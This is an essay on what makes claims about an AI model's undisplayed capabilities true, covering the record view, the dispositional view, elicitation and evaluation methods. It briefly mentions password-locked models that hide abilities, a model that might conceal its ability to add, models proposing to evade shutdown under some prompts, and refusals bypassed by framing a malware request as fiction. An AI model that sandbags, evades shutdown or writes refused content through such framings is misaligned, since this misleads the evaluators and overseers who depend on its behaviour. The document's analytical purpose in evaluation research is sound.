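# What fixes a model's undisplayed capabilities: observed behaviour, internal workings and elicitation

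## What a capability claim says and what could make it true

A capability claim is a statement about what an AI model can or cannot do, such as that it can translate Swahili or that it cannot plan a cyberattack. Developers publish such claims when they release a model, and regulators increasingly ask for them. Most of the evidence comes from evaluators, who give models inputs and score the outputs. The claims usually go beyond what the tests have shown. An evaluator who has watched a model fail a thousand times to write a working exploit may report that it cannot write one. Another may credit a model with a skill that no test has yet brought out. Both claims are about undisplayed capabilities, and it is not obvious what would make either of them true. It could be the outputs the model has produced so far, the outputs it would produce on untried inputs, or the weights and computations inside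 it.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text that may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Its vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). The model turns each token of the input into a list of numbers and puts those numbers through many layers of arithmetic. Training sets the constants in that arithmetic, called the weights. The architecture is the plan of the calculation, and the activations are the intermediate numbers it produces for a particular input. The output is one score for every token in the vocabulary.

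*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through a toy case with a vocabulary of three tokens. The input is "The dog chased", and the scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". Raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. A sampling rule then picks the next token, here at random with those probabilities. The rule's main setting is the temperature, a number that divides the scores before they are converted to probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "cat" rises to about 0.86, and at 2 it falls to about 0.50 (the paper prints 0.90 and 0.46, which do not follow from its scores). At a temperature of zero the rule always picks the top-scoring token. The chosen token is added to the end of the input, and the calculation repeats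 until the text is complete.

The weights stay the same throughout. Running the same input through them again gives the same probabilities, apart from small rounding differences between machines, and only the draw from those probabilities changes.

### The model and the conditions under which it runs

Strictly speaking, a model is a fixed set of weights together with an architecture. The prompt, the sampling settings and any tools are conditions under which someone runs it. This distinction is partly a convention (one could count the temperature as part of the model if nobody ever changed it), but it matches how evaluators talk, since they vary the conditions and still refer to the same model. Under this definition, further training produces a different model because it changes the weights.

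Most people use models inside a larger system. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness, the code that builds the prompts, calls external tools, stores results and loops until the task is finished. A score from such a system measures the model and harness together.

Published research often omits the conditions under which a model was tested. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic papers that evaluate language models and found that only 21.2% of the full texts on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. They describe a hypothetical but typical clinical study that tests a small model with a bare prompt and no tools, then concludes that language models fail at diagnosis. In their view, a capability claim that omits how the testers ran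 the model is really a claim about a test configuration.

Performance is how well a model does on particular inputs under particular conditions. Capability is what it is able to do, and performance can understate or overstate it. Van Duijn and colleagues trace the distinction to cognitive science, where a child may fail a test of whether she understands other people's beliefs because the wording confused her. They compare this to a base model, which has not had the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. It may be unable to answer in the format a test requires, yet give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one. An evaluator will then mark a failure if they read only the text, but may not if they check the probabilities. A model may also pass without having the capability if the test questions and answers were in its training data.

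Elicitation is any effort to make a model show a capability. Prompting means rewording the request, adding worked examples or asking for intermediate steps. Tools and scaffolding can run the model's code or feed its errors back to it. Steering adds numbers to the model's activations as it runs to push the output in a chosen direction. Fine-tuning trains the model further, usually on examples of the task.

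METR, an independent evaluator cited by Gringras and Salahshoor, found that on some agentic tasks the choice of elicitation method made more difference than the model version. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) describes these methods as exposing different fractions of a model's latent behaviour. "Exposing" implies that the behaviour was already there, which is disputed for fine-tuning.

### What fixes what

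B fixes A when two things alike in B cannot differ in A. Philosophers say that A supervenes on B, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) sums up as "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference." Its example is a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule. The copy must have the same shapes and colours as the original, because the arrangement of molecules fixes those, but it need not have the same price.

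The "cannot" matters because two things may happen to match even when they don't have to. The relation is transitive: if C fixes B and B fixes A, then C fixes A. But C can fix B without B fixing C. Fixing is also not enough for explanation. Every object is identical with itself, so no two objects can differ in that respect, and being an antique therefore trivially fixes being self-identical, though nobody would say that things are self-identical because of their age.

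Three things might fix a model's capabilities.

- The test record is the finite set of inputs the model has received, with the outputs it gave.
- The input-output profile is the model's output probabilities for every possible input, tried or untried. A model accepts inputs only up to some maximum length, so the profile is a finite table, though no one could ever write it out.
- The internals are the weights and the computations they carry out.

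In a frozen model, one whose weights no longer change, the internals and the sampling rule together fix the profile, so two models with the same architecture, weights and sampling rule must assign the same probability to every output. The profile in turn fixes the output probabilities on any test an evaluator might set. It does not completely fix the record, because outputs are drawn at random. Two runs of the toy model on "The dog chased" at a temperature of 1 will produce different words about half the time. At a temperature of zero there is no random draw, so the profile fixes every answer.

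Neither step works in reverse. Take the step from internals to profile. Inside a layer, each hidden unit computes a number from the layer's input, and the layer adds up the results, each multiplied by an output weight:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂x + b₂) + … + aₙσ(wₙx + bₙ)

Here σ is a fixed function that every unit applies, w and b are a unit's incoming weights, and a is its output weight. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains that reordering the units changes the list of weights but not the function the layer computes, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. If two units contribute 12 and −1, the layer outputs 11 in either order. A layer of 1,000 units has 1,000! orderings, a number with more than 2,500 digits, and they all compute the same function. The 2025 survey *Symmetry in Neural Network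 Parameter Spaces* shows that the same is true of reordering the attention heads in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models.

This difference could be trivial, since shuffled units are the same units in another order, and no one would expect a capability to depend on that. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) gives this view some support. It shows that, outside a negligible set of exceptional cases, two attention layers that compute the same function have the same weights up to known rearrangements of this kind. But the result assumes that the layers agree on every sequence of real-valued vectors. A language model receives only the vectors that its tokens produce, which are a far smaller set, so two models could share a whole input-output profile without meeting that condition. The result also doesn't cover models with different architectures.

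The reverse step, from record to profile, fails for a simpler reason, which is that there are too many possible inputs to test. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰ prompts of exactly 20 tokens, or about 10⁹⁴. An evaluator who ran a trillion of them (10¹²) would have covered one part in 10⁸². Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, but if only one in 10⁴⁰ made sense, there would still be 10⁵⁴ sensible ones, and real prompts often run to thousands of tokens. The record therefore leaves almost the whole profile logically open, though how well one can predict the untested part is a separate question.

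Suppose an evaluator asks two models for the sum of each of the 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, always in the same words and at a temperature of zero. Both models get every sum right, so their records are identical. She never asks for 100 + 7, which one model would answer with 107 and the other with 17. Their profiles therefore differ, and since the models have the same sampling rule, their internals must differ too. Researchers build such pairs on purpose with password-locked models, which are trained to perform well only when the prompt contains a set string.

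These two models would give different outputs for 100 + 7, but it is harder to say whether they differ in the ability to add two-digit numbers. The main views of capability differ on cases like this. On the record view, a capability claim says only what a model showed under a stated test. On the dispositional view, it says what the model would do under suitable conditions, whether or not they ever arise. On the mechanism view, its truth depends on how the internals produce the outputs, so two models with the same behavioural profile might still differ in capability. Luck in sampling aside, all three are consistent with the claim that models with the same internals, run in the same way, have the same capabilities. They differ on whether something less detailed than the internals is enough to determine a model's capabilities.

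### Three claims that share a wording

Suppose a developer says that a model can find security flaws in web servers. The sentence has at least three readings.

The claim may mean that some reasonable prompt gets the model to produce text identifying the flaw. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) formalises this idea by counting a capability as present if average performance, over a range of questions and prompts, stays significantly above a baseline and holds up under small changes of wording. Such a claim is about a region of the model's input-output profile, and an evaluator has to specify the region and the baseline.

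Or it may mean that the model can do it with tools and scaffolding, such as a harness that lets it run code, read the error and try again. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that the whole system may have a capacity that the bare model lacks. In their example, the cooperative card game Hanabi, adding steps for explicit reasoning and verification turned failed coordination into reasonable play. The model's profile still matters, because it includes the model's reply to every result a tool might return. But the tools matter too, since the same model might find the flaw with a debugger and miss it without one, in which case the claim is true only of the system that includes the debugger.

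The third reading is that the model could do it after further training. Since training changes the weights, this is a claim about a model that does not exist yet, and about the data and procedure that would produce it. The profile is demonstrably not enough here. In *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, Kim (2026) took a partly trained transformer of 123.8 million weights and rescaled pairs of its matrices, multiplying one by a constant and dividing the other by the same constant. The two factors cancel, so the rescaled copy computes the same function, but it trains differently. A standard optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, takes steps of about the same size whether or not a matrix has been rescaled, so the steps are too small for the enlarged matrix and too large for the shrunken one. After further training, the rescaled copy's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model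 predicts text, was 3.78 points higher than the original's.

Kim's model was small, the imbalance was deliberate, and rebalancing the matrices during training removed nearly all of the damage. A gap in perplexity also doesn't show that one copy gained a skill the other lacked. Still, two models with the same input-output profile can respond differently to the same training, so whether a claim about what a model could learn is true depends on the model's weights, or something close to them.

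Steering complicates the division. *The Master Key Hypothesis* separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which need training. This groups steering with prompting, and neither changes the weights. But steering changes the activations, and the profile covers only what a model does without such changes. If two models have identical profiles but order their hidden units differently, adding the same number to the fifth hidden unit of each may produce different outputs.

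### What makes a claim true and what is evidence for it

The fact that we find out what a model can do by testing it does not show that a capability claim is about the test results. Similarly, even though the weights produce everything a model does, it does not follow that we must read them to know what it can do. A fever can be good evidence of an infection without being the infection, and a doctor can diagnose an infection without seeing the microbe.

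The same holds for models. Someone who thinks that a capability depends on the internals may have to rely on test scores because the developer keeps the weights private. Someone who thinks that it consists in what the model would do on untried inputs may examine the internals to help predict those outputs. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* that evaluators could find how difficult mathematics problems must be before a model starts to fail, without knowing why it fails. Even complete evidence about one domain leaves a logical gap because, as Bertrand Russell observed in 1918, no number of particular facts yields a general fact by deduction. Under that wording, the 10,000 correct sums entail that the model gets every two-digit sum right only with the added premise that there are no other two-digit sums.

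The difference between an output the model would give and a mechanism it contains matters most when nobody can run the decisive test. Voudouris and colleagues consider a model that may be able to set out the synthesis of a harmful chemical, though no test that anyone could ethically run brings this out. They suggest measuring the ability on harmless tasks with the same structure and extrapolating, as engineers estimate the strength of a material without breaking it. Better experiments could help show whether the harmless tasks are similar enough, but they would not settle whether the estimate is of an output or a mechanism.

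## The view that a capability is what has been shown under a stated test

An evaluator who does not want to guess at outputs nobody has seen can report that a model wrote no working exploit in 1,000 attempts with a given prompt, set of tools and scoring rule, rather than that it cannot write one. On the record view, she leaves nothing out, because a capability claim properly covers only what a model has done under a stated test.

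### Why stay with the test

Other people can check a claim about what a model has shown under a stated test by running the same test on the same weights. A rule that names a test and a pass mark also gives a developer and a regulator the same answer, even if they disagree about what the model can "really" do. Claims about hidden abilities are harder to check, because someone who believes that a model has a latent ability in chemistry can count each success as a sign of it and blame each failure on a bad prompt. No result can count against that belief unless he says in advance which failures would change his mind.

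In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) describe a testing system that works this way. It records each measurement with the model's name, the attribute, the number of samples, the settings, the dataset and a hash of the test plan (a short code that changes if anyone edits the plan). If nobody has measured an attribute, the system leaves it blank rather than entering a zero or an average. In one test, an AI agent translated code from the Oracle database system to PostgreSQL, and the team compared 216 pieces of the result with the behaviour of a real Oracle database. The agent had accepted 114 pieces as correct, but 25 of those were wrong or unverifiable, so anyone relying on its own report would have overrated it.

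### Operationalism

This view has a well-known precedent in physics, called operationalism. Percy Bridgman produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, and the existing gauges broke down. He therefore had to ask what a claim about pressure meant when no instrument could measure it. His answer in 1927, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts, was that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations", chiefly acts of measurement.

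Bridgman applied it even to length. People measure a table with a ruler, but they work out the distance to the moon from the time light takes to go there and back. Those are different operations, so strictly speaking they define different concepts. Bridgman let physicists use one word for both if the methods agreed wherever both worked, but as a convenience, not as proof that they measured the same thing.

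He later softened the doctrine, writing in 1938 that it was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". Some of the psychologists who adopted it held a milder version. Edward Tolman measured hunger in rats by the time since their last feeding, but he did not deny that hunger was a feeling. His definition fixed what he would count as evidence of hunger in his experiments and left open what makes it true that a rat is hungry.

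Most AI researchers who define capability by a protocol seem to have a policy of this sort. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, defines capability as "what the AI system can do under a stated evaluation protocol". He wants to avoid reading intentions into a model's outputs, and he stays agnostic about its inner workings. His experiment, which measured tendencies rather than skills, shows why the protocol matters. One model proposed things such as evading shutdown 81.69% of the time with one short addition to the prompt and 2.82% of the time with another. Yet he also discusses removing a "latent ability" from a model's weights, which would make little sense if abilities were only test results.

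Grynets and colleagues likewise call their list of capabilities a "bookkeeping device" and make no claim about how models organise them internally. *CreditAudit* (2026), which deals with choosing a model for deployment, treats capability as "a quantity conditional on the interaction setting", which includes such things as the system prompt and the required output format. None of these authors needs to deny that there are facts about inputs nobody has tried. The full record view requires denying this, or at least denying that a capability claim could be about such facts, and that denial needs a further argument.

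### Dummett on the man who never faced danger

Michael Dummett, a British philosopher of logic and language, gave an argument of the form this view needs in his 1959 paper "Truth". His example, quoted in the errata to Weisberger's *Haack on Dummett* (1989), is a man called Jones who has died without ever encountering danger. The argument concludes that there may be no fact about whether Jones was brave.

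1. To say that Jones was brave is to say that he would have acted bravely if he had met danger. To say that he was not brave is to say that he would not have.
2. A conditional like this cannot be true on its own. Something else has to make it true.
3. Jones never met danger, and nothing else about his life gives grounds for either conditional.
4. So neither conditional is true, and neither is "Jones was brave" or "Jones was not brave".

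In the third step, Dummett asks us to suppose that we would still have no reason to assert either conditional, however many facts we learned of the kind people normally use to judge what someone would have done.

The argument depends on its second step, which Dummett (1991) states more exactly in *The Logical Basis of Metaphysics*. A statement is barely true if it is true but no other true statements make it so. "It is raining or snowing" is never barely true, since when it is true, it is true because it is raining or because it is snowing. Some statements must be barely true, but Dummett agreed with Isaiah Berlin that conditionals about what would have happened are not among them. If that is right, the principle of bivalence, that every statement is either true or false, fails for statements about Jones's courage.

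Dummett regards it as a fallacy to argue that, since Jones would either have acted bravely or not, one of the two conditionals must be true. An untossed coin would have landed heads or tails, but it does not follow that there is a fact about which. Anyone who draws this conclusion about Jones has to assume that the matter was already settled, which is the point in dispute.

A realist about character has a better reply. *A guide to reading "The Reality of the Past"*, written for students of a 1969 paper by Dummett, explains that on this view brave behaviour comes from being a brave person and is evidence of it, so Jones was either brave or not, even if we can never find out. Some mechanism of character in him would make one of the conditionals true. In Weisberger's summary, Dummett answers that "brave" would then have a meaning we never gave it, because we learned to apply the word by looking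 at what people do. The 1969 paper also argues more generally that we show we understand a statement by how we respond to evidence for and against it, and that it is hard to see how a truth beyond all evidence could play any part in that.

Even if we accept this, it does not follow that Jones lacked courage. Intuitionist mathematics recognises no mathematical truth beyond what we can prove, so "not P", as Wright notes in *Dummett and Revisionism* (1981), amounts to a proof that nobody could prove P. If we applied that rule to Jones, we could say that he was not brave because nobody could ever establish that he was, but Wright sees little reason to apply it. An evaluator who reads "never shown" as "unable" makes a similar inference. Someone who follows Dummett should instead leave the entry blank, as Grynets and colleagues do.

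### A model that nobody has tested

Suppose nobody ever asked a model to translate Welsh, and the developer still has its weights. The third step of the argument about Jones fails for this model, so the argument doesn't show that there is no fact about whether it can translate Welsh. At a temperature of zero, the model's answer to any Welsh passage follows from its weights by a finite series of arithmetic steps. If it would translate the passage correctly, this is true because of the weights and the arithmetic, so it is not barely true.

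Dummett's own remarks support this reply. He observes that even intuitionists treat a mathematical question as having an answer if some finite procedure would settle it, even one too long for anyone to carry out, because each step has a definite result. He also observes that someone who identifies mental events with events in the brain can keep bivalence for statements about the mind. His complaint about a mechanism of character is also much weaker for models. A person who says that a model can translate Welsh can mean only that it would produce good translations, which people already know how to judge. The weights are the causal basis of this disposition, meaning that they are what makes the model able to produce them.

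The developer can also run the model tomorrow, whereas nobody can bring Jones back and test copies of him in a thousand fires. Dummett makes a related point about an imaginary being who can settle any question in arithmetic. If the being existed and was certain to reply, we could reason as though every such question had an answer, but merely imagining the being doesn't justify that reasoning. Stored weights are like a being that does exist, at least for questions about the model's own outputs. If the developer had deleted every copy, one could still deny that there was a fact about what the model could do, but only by doubting that there are facts about past weights that left no trace, which is a doubt about the past in general rather than about capabilities.

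Part of the argument still holds. At a temperature above zero, the weights settle the probability of each output, so a claim about that probability can be true. But they don't settle which output the model would have given on a run that never took place, so nothing makes a claim about that particular output true. The weights also can't settle every question about a test that involves people. Whether a model could have persuaded a certain voter depends partly on how she would have responded. If nothing about her settles that either, then, as with Jones, nothing makes the claim true.

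The word for the capability may also be too vague. If a model would translate Welsh recipes well and Welsh contracts badly, the arithmetic determines every output but not whether this counts as being able to translate Welsh. But evaluators can decide what they mean by the word, and once they have, whether the model has the capability usually doesn't depend on them. So for written tasks at a temperature of zero, Dummett's argument gives the record view very little support.

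### One test, one capability

If a capability is whatever a particular test measures, every new test defines a new capability. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel raised this objection to Bridgman's view, warning that it would endlessly multiply concepts of length and temperature. The problem is worse for language models, because their scores often change with small details of the prompt. Grynets and colleagues found that one rewrite of an instruction raised accuracy at sorting users' requests by 4.6 percentage points in one deployment, lowered it by 3.4 points in a second and made no difference in a third. On a strict reading of the view, these results concern six capabilities, one for each pairing of instruction and deployment, and it is hard to say what the rewrite improved or harmed.

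Bridgman's concession that two methods may share a name if their results agree does not help much. *Operationism again* gives the example of a thermometer in someone's mouth and a tape measure around his belly that both read 37. The agreement means nothing unless we have some idea of what both instruments are supposed to measure. Similarly, two benchmarks may rank models in the same order because both measure reasoning skill, or because the questions from both leaked into the training data.

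The leak raises a further difficulty. One would normally say that a model which had memorised the answers scored highly without having the ability. On a strict record view this cannot happen, because the test defines the ability and so cannot mismeasure it. The philosopher Donald Gillies made this point against extreme operationalism, and psychologists have long recognised a related one. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 claim that the question of a test's validity arises when the attribute it is meant to measure is not "operationally defined". A strict record view removes that question by definition, although it is the question benchmark users most need to ask.

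Nor does a list of right and wrong answers yield a capability score by itself. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that reading a score as a capability already presupposes a theory of what being capable means. Most evaluations average the answers, so that every question counts equally. Item response theory, a standard method in educational testing, assumes in its most common form that the probability of a correct answer is

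1 / (1 + e^−(aθ − b))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Take two questions with b = 0, where a is 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second. A model that gets only the first right and a model that gets only the second right both score 50%. But the values of θ that best fit their answers are about 0.86 and −0.86. A defender of the record view can write the choice of method into the protocol. She will then find it hard to say why anyone should prefer one method to another, since each is correct about the capability it defines.

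### Can a test give a model an ability?

Suppose that on Tuesday an evaluator gives the untested model fifty Welsh passages, and it translates them all well. If the capability is the record of success, the model acquired it on Tuesday, although none of its weights changed. This seems absurd, since we would normally say that the model could already translate Welsh on Monday and the evaluator discovered this on Tuesday.

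The defender can answer that the test changed only what people could justifiably claim, because before Tuesday the entry was blank. This is a reasonable account of evidence. But if she also accepts that the model would have translated the passages on Monday, she needs a reason for refusing to call that fact about the model a capability. If she does not accept it, she loses one of the main attractions of her view, which is that tests are repeatable. Calling a test repeatable means that another run would give much the same result, and that is also a claim about a run that has not happened.

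Evaluators usually answer both objections by tying each claim to a test protocol. They report that the model scored 92% on a named set of passages, with a given prompt and scoring rule, rather than that it can translate Welsh. The number of tests then doesn't matter, because nobody claims that each one measures a separate capability, and nobody has to say that the model gained a capability on the day it was tested.

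Tying capability claims to a stated test considerably limits their use. Grynets and colleagues allow a comparison of two values only if they concern the same attribute, come from the same dataset and share an evaluation context, which includes the version of the scoring software. They regard comparisons across contexts as meaningless. That is sensible for a test bench, but people usually want to know about a capability because they intend to use the model somewhere else. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) accordingly requires that capability scores be informative about a wide range of tasks. A claim tied to one stated test does not meet this requirement without a further premise about how the test relates to those tasks.

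The same gap affects regulation. Regulators can easily enforce a pass mark on a named test, but a developer could meet it with a model that would act dangerously under a slightly different prompt. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against relying on benchmark results alone as assurance of safety or capability in policy decisions.

Indexing capability claims to a test protocol also makes it very hard for an evaluator to be wrong. Suppose one evaluator reports that a model solved none of a set of hacking tasks, and another later gets it to solve most of them with a better prompt. Both of their claims are true, because they concern different protocols. But anyone who took the first result as an upper bound on what the model could do was badly misled.

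## The view that a capability is what the model would do under suitable conditions

On the dispositional view, the model could have solved most of the hacking tasks even if nobody had ever tried the better prompt. The first evaluator would still have been wrong to report that it could not, because the model would have solved them if she had given it that prompt.

A disposition is a property such as fragility or solubility. A glass that stays in a cupboard for fifty years is fragile because it would break if someone dropped it. By the definition given in the simple conditional analysis, something is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if and only if it would respond in that way if exposed to it. Similarly, a model can translate Welsh if and only if it would produce good translations if someone asked for them.

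The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle among the supporters of this analysis. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle called statements about dispositions "inference-tickets". In his view, someone who calls a sugar lump soluble licenses others to predict that it will dissolve in water, but does not report a hidden state of the sugar that causes it to dissolve. On this account, an evaluator who says that a model can translate Welsh entitles people to expect good translations without telling them anything about the weights.

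Sugar dissolves because of some property it has. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson argued in 1982 that every disposition must have a causal basis, a property that, together with the stimulus, causes the response. This is compatible with Ryle's account of what statements about dispositions mean. Similarly, a model's weights can make a claim about its capabilities true even if the claim doesn't mention them.

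### Finks, masks and mimics

The simple analysis is false, because something may interfere when the stimulus arrives. The philosopher C. B. Martin showed this in 1994 with an imaginary device he called an electro-fink, which senses when a conductor touches a live wire and immediately cuts the current. The wire is live, meaning it is disposed to conduct electricity when touched, but it would not conduct if something touched it. The device can also work in reverse, making a dead wire live when touched. In general, a fink removes or creates a disposition in response to the stimulus that was supposed to reveal it.

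David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, describes a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass. If anyone strikes it, he will toughen it before the cracks can spread. The glass is a perfect duplicate of unprotected glasses from the same production line, so Lewis concludes that it is equally fragile. He repairs the conditional analysis by adding the disposition's causal basis. In slightly simplified form, his version says that a thing has a disposition if and only if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if it underwent the stimulus and kept B for long enough, the stimulus and B would together cause the response. The protected glass counts as fragile under this version because it would break if it were struck and kept its molecular structure.

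A fink for a language model would have to change the weights. For example, a program could detect questions about nerve agents and swap in a copy of the model from which the developer has removed the relevant chemistry knowledge through training. The original model could answer, but no test through that service would show it. In the opposite case, a system that trains itself on each prompt before answering might acquire a skill from the test. Such cases are rare in ordinary evaluations, because the weights don't change while the model reads a prompt and writes a reply. Lewis's condition that the thing keeps its causal basis therefore usually holds without any effort from the evaluator.

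Masks, which leave a disposition in place but block its effect, are far more common. Bird (2004), in *Antidotes all the way down?*, gives the example of arsenic, which remains poisonous when someone takes it with dimercaprol, although the dimercaprol may save him. Lewis's repair does not help, because the arsenic can fail to kill while keeping all its properties. An output filter similarly masks a model's abilities. The model writes the dangerous passage, and a separate program deletes it before the user sees it. Voudouris and colleagues compare the filtered model to a fragile glass in a protective box, and warn evaluators not to measure the model and filter together when they want to know about the model.

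Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, also seems to hide abilities without removing them, since users often get round it with an unusual prompt. But the training changes the weights, so whatever hides the abilities is inside the model. Handfield and Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, argue that a lasting mask inside an object removes the disposition altogether. They imagine Joon, who cannot digest the lactose in milk and so stirs the missing enzyme into his drink, and Jim, whose body makes the enzyme. Joon is lactose intolerant and has taken an antidote, but nobody would call Jim lactose intolerant.

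If they are right, a model that always refuses a plain request for malware is not disposed to write malware in response to plain requests. That seems correct, and it requires little change to the usual way of speaking. If the same model writes the malware when the user presents the request as part of a novel, it is still disposed to do so in response to that prompt. Refusal training counts as a mask as long as the capability claim covers prompts that get past it.

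A mimic produces the response without the disposition. Handfield and Bird describe an iron cooking pot with a grenade attached, which would break if struck even though it isn't fragile. Similarly, a model that cannot add will appear to do so if a harness detects sums in the user's message and sends them to a calculator. In Lewis's example, a weak and peaceful man called Willie has a very large brother. People who bother Willie get hurt, but the dangerous disposition is his brother's.

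Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, go further and argue that intelligence never belongs to an agent alone. They compare an agent in its context to a circuit made of a battery, a wire and a socket, which is disposed to light bulbs though none of its parts is. They hold that only an agent together with its context is disposed to perform tasks successfully, and they infer that the intelligence of different agents is incommensurable. Their point about dispositions suits a claim about a model with a debugger. But they accept that the battery on its own is disposed to drive a current through any wire that someone attaches. Similarly, a model on its own may be disposed to use a debugger well, and evaluators can compare two models in this respect by giving both the same debugger.

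### Success when the model tries

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this tradition to language models. They too count only the weights and architecture as the model, so even the tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, is part of what they call the background conditions. An evaluator first chooses a set of queries and decides what counts as success. For two-digit addition, a query is a pair such as (23, 34), and the model succeeds if it outputs the sum. A prompting strategy turns each query into an input, such as "What is 23 + 34?"

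They begin with a definition that they think most AI researchers already use: a model is able to do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which it reliably succeeds across the queries. This is called the existential analysis because it requires only that such conditions exist. They assess it against three requirements.

- **Reliability.** More reliable success should be stronger evidence of the ability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has some chance of producing any text at all, including a correct proof, but it would be absurd to say that it can prove theorems.
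- **Competence and performance.** The ability should stay the same when only the method of bringing it out changes. Worked examples in the prompt can raise a model's score without giving it a new ability.
- **Non-coincidence.** A success that comes about by accident should not count as evidence of the ability.

The existential analysis does well on the first two and fails the third. Harding and Sharadin cite McCoy and colleagues (2019) on BERT, an early language model from Google. BERT scored highly on a test of whether a conclusion follows from some premises, but largely by using rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its scores fell on new examples for which those rules give the wrong answer. BERT had still reliably succeeded under some set of conditions, those of the original test, so an evaluator who relied on that test would have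 credited it with an ability to draw inferences.

Harding and Sharadin therefore keep the clause about background conditions and change what has to hold under them. On their analysis, a model is able to do a task if and only if there are background conditions under which this conditional holds reliably across the queries: if the model's output is best explained by its being directed at the task, the model succeeds at it. For short, they say that the model succeeds when it "tries", without assuming that it has intentions or is an agent. They count an explanation as good to the extent that it correctly predicts what the model would have output given a different input.

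This separates two quantities that an ordinary score runs together. If we count only successes that come from trying, then

P(success) = P(tries) × P(succeeds, given that it tries)

A model that attempts 2% of the requests for a phishing email and succeeds in 95% of its attempts produces one in 1.9% of cases. A model that attempts every request and succeeds 10% of the time scores much higher, although it is worse at writing phishing emails. Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples in a prompt help partly by showing the model which task to attempt, which raises its attempt rate, while asking for intermediate steps raises the success rate of its attempts. In their view, training on human preferences mostly lowers the attempt rate for harmful tasks and leaves the success rate of attempts unchanged. As evidence, they note that such training changes the weights very little compared with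 the training before it, and that unusual prompts can get around its effects.

To apply the definition, an evaluator runs many queries under several sets of conditions, discards every output that was not an attempt and scores the rest. She has to decide in advance what counts as an attempt. Otherwise she could discard every wrong answer as a non-attempt, and any model would appear to succeed whenever it tried. Harding and Sharadin also warn against drawing conclusions about a whole domain from a model that tries on only a narrow range of queries.

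### Testing whether a model is adding

Their test for an attempt has two conditions. The output must change when the evaluator changes the input in a way that matters to the task, and it must stay the same when the change does not matter. They illustrate the test with three prompts that all produce the answer 57. The first asks for 23 + 34, the second tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, and the third tells it to output a random number between 50 and 60. The table shows expected answers, not experimental results.

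| Prompt | Original answer | 23 becomes 24 | "+" becomes "plus" | Is the model trying to add? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is 23 + 34? | 57 | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| Output 57 whatever I ask. What is 23 + 34? | 57 | 57 | 57 | No, because it ignores a change that matters |
| Output a random number from 50 to 60. What is 23 + 34? | 57 | Probably not 57 | Probably not 57 | No, because it reacts to a change that doesn't matter |

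The second answer is correct only because the user dictated it. An evaluator can confirm this by replacing 57 with 61 in the instruction and leaving the sum unchanged. A model that is repeating the number it was given will answer 61.

One change of each kind isn't enough, because the model can meet both conditions by chance. If the model in the third case picks each of the eleven numbers equally often, it has a 10 in 11 chance of giving a new answer when 23 becomes 24, and a 1 in 11 chance of repeating 57 when "+" becomes "plus". It meets both conditions about 8% of the time. With three rewordings instead of one, it does so less than 0.1% of the time.

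The evaluator also has to choose changes that alter the correct answer, because the first condition works only with those. Replacing 23 + 34 with 24 + 33 changes the query, but a model that is adding will answer 57 again.

A harder case is a model whose answers are always one too high. It gives 58 for 23 + 34 and 59 for 24 + 34, and rewording the question makes no difference. It meets both conditions, so the evaluator would conclude that it was trying to add and failing every time. A better explanation is that it computes x + y + 1, which it could hardly do so consistently without being able to add. A model hiding its ability to add might behave this way. The two conditions are therefore only a first check, and the evaluator still has to compare the predictions of rival explanations. Harding and Sharadin allow for this, since they offer the test as one way to apply their definition, not as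 the definition itself.

### Capability as a curve

A yes-or-no verdict also leaves out how a model's success depends on the difficulty of the task. Voudouris and colleagues define a capability by this relationship, which they write as

p(v | π, θ)

Here v is the behaviour of interest (such as giving the right answer), π represents the features of the situation that affect it, and θ represents the relevant properties of the model. An evaluator keeps the model fixed, varies π and estimates how often v occurs. For arithmetic, π might include how many steps and digits a problem has and how much carrying it involves.

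Suppose a test has equal numbers of problems at each length from one to eight steps. One model solves every problem of up to five steps and none of the longer ones. Another solves 62.5% of the problems at every length. Both score 62.5% overall, but the first would probably fail nearly every nine-step problem, while the second would probably solve more than half of them. Voudouris and colleagues compare such an average to measuring the temperature of tea by dipping in some chocolate, a few hands and several tubes of unknown liquid, then reporting what fraction reacted.

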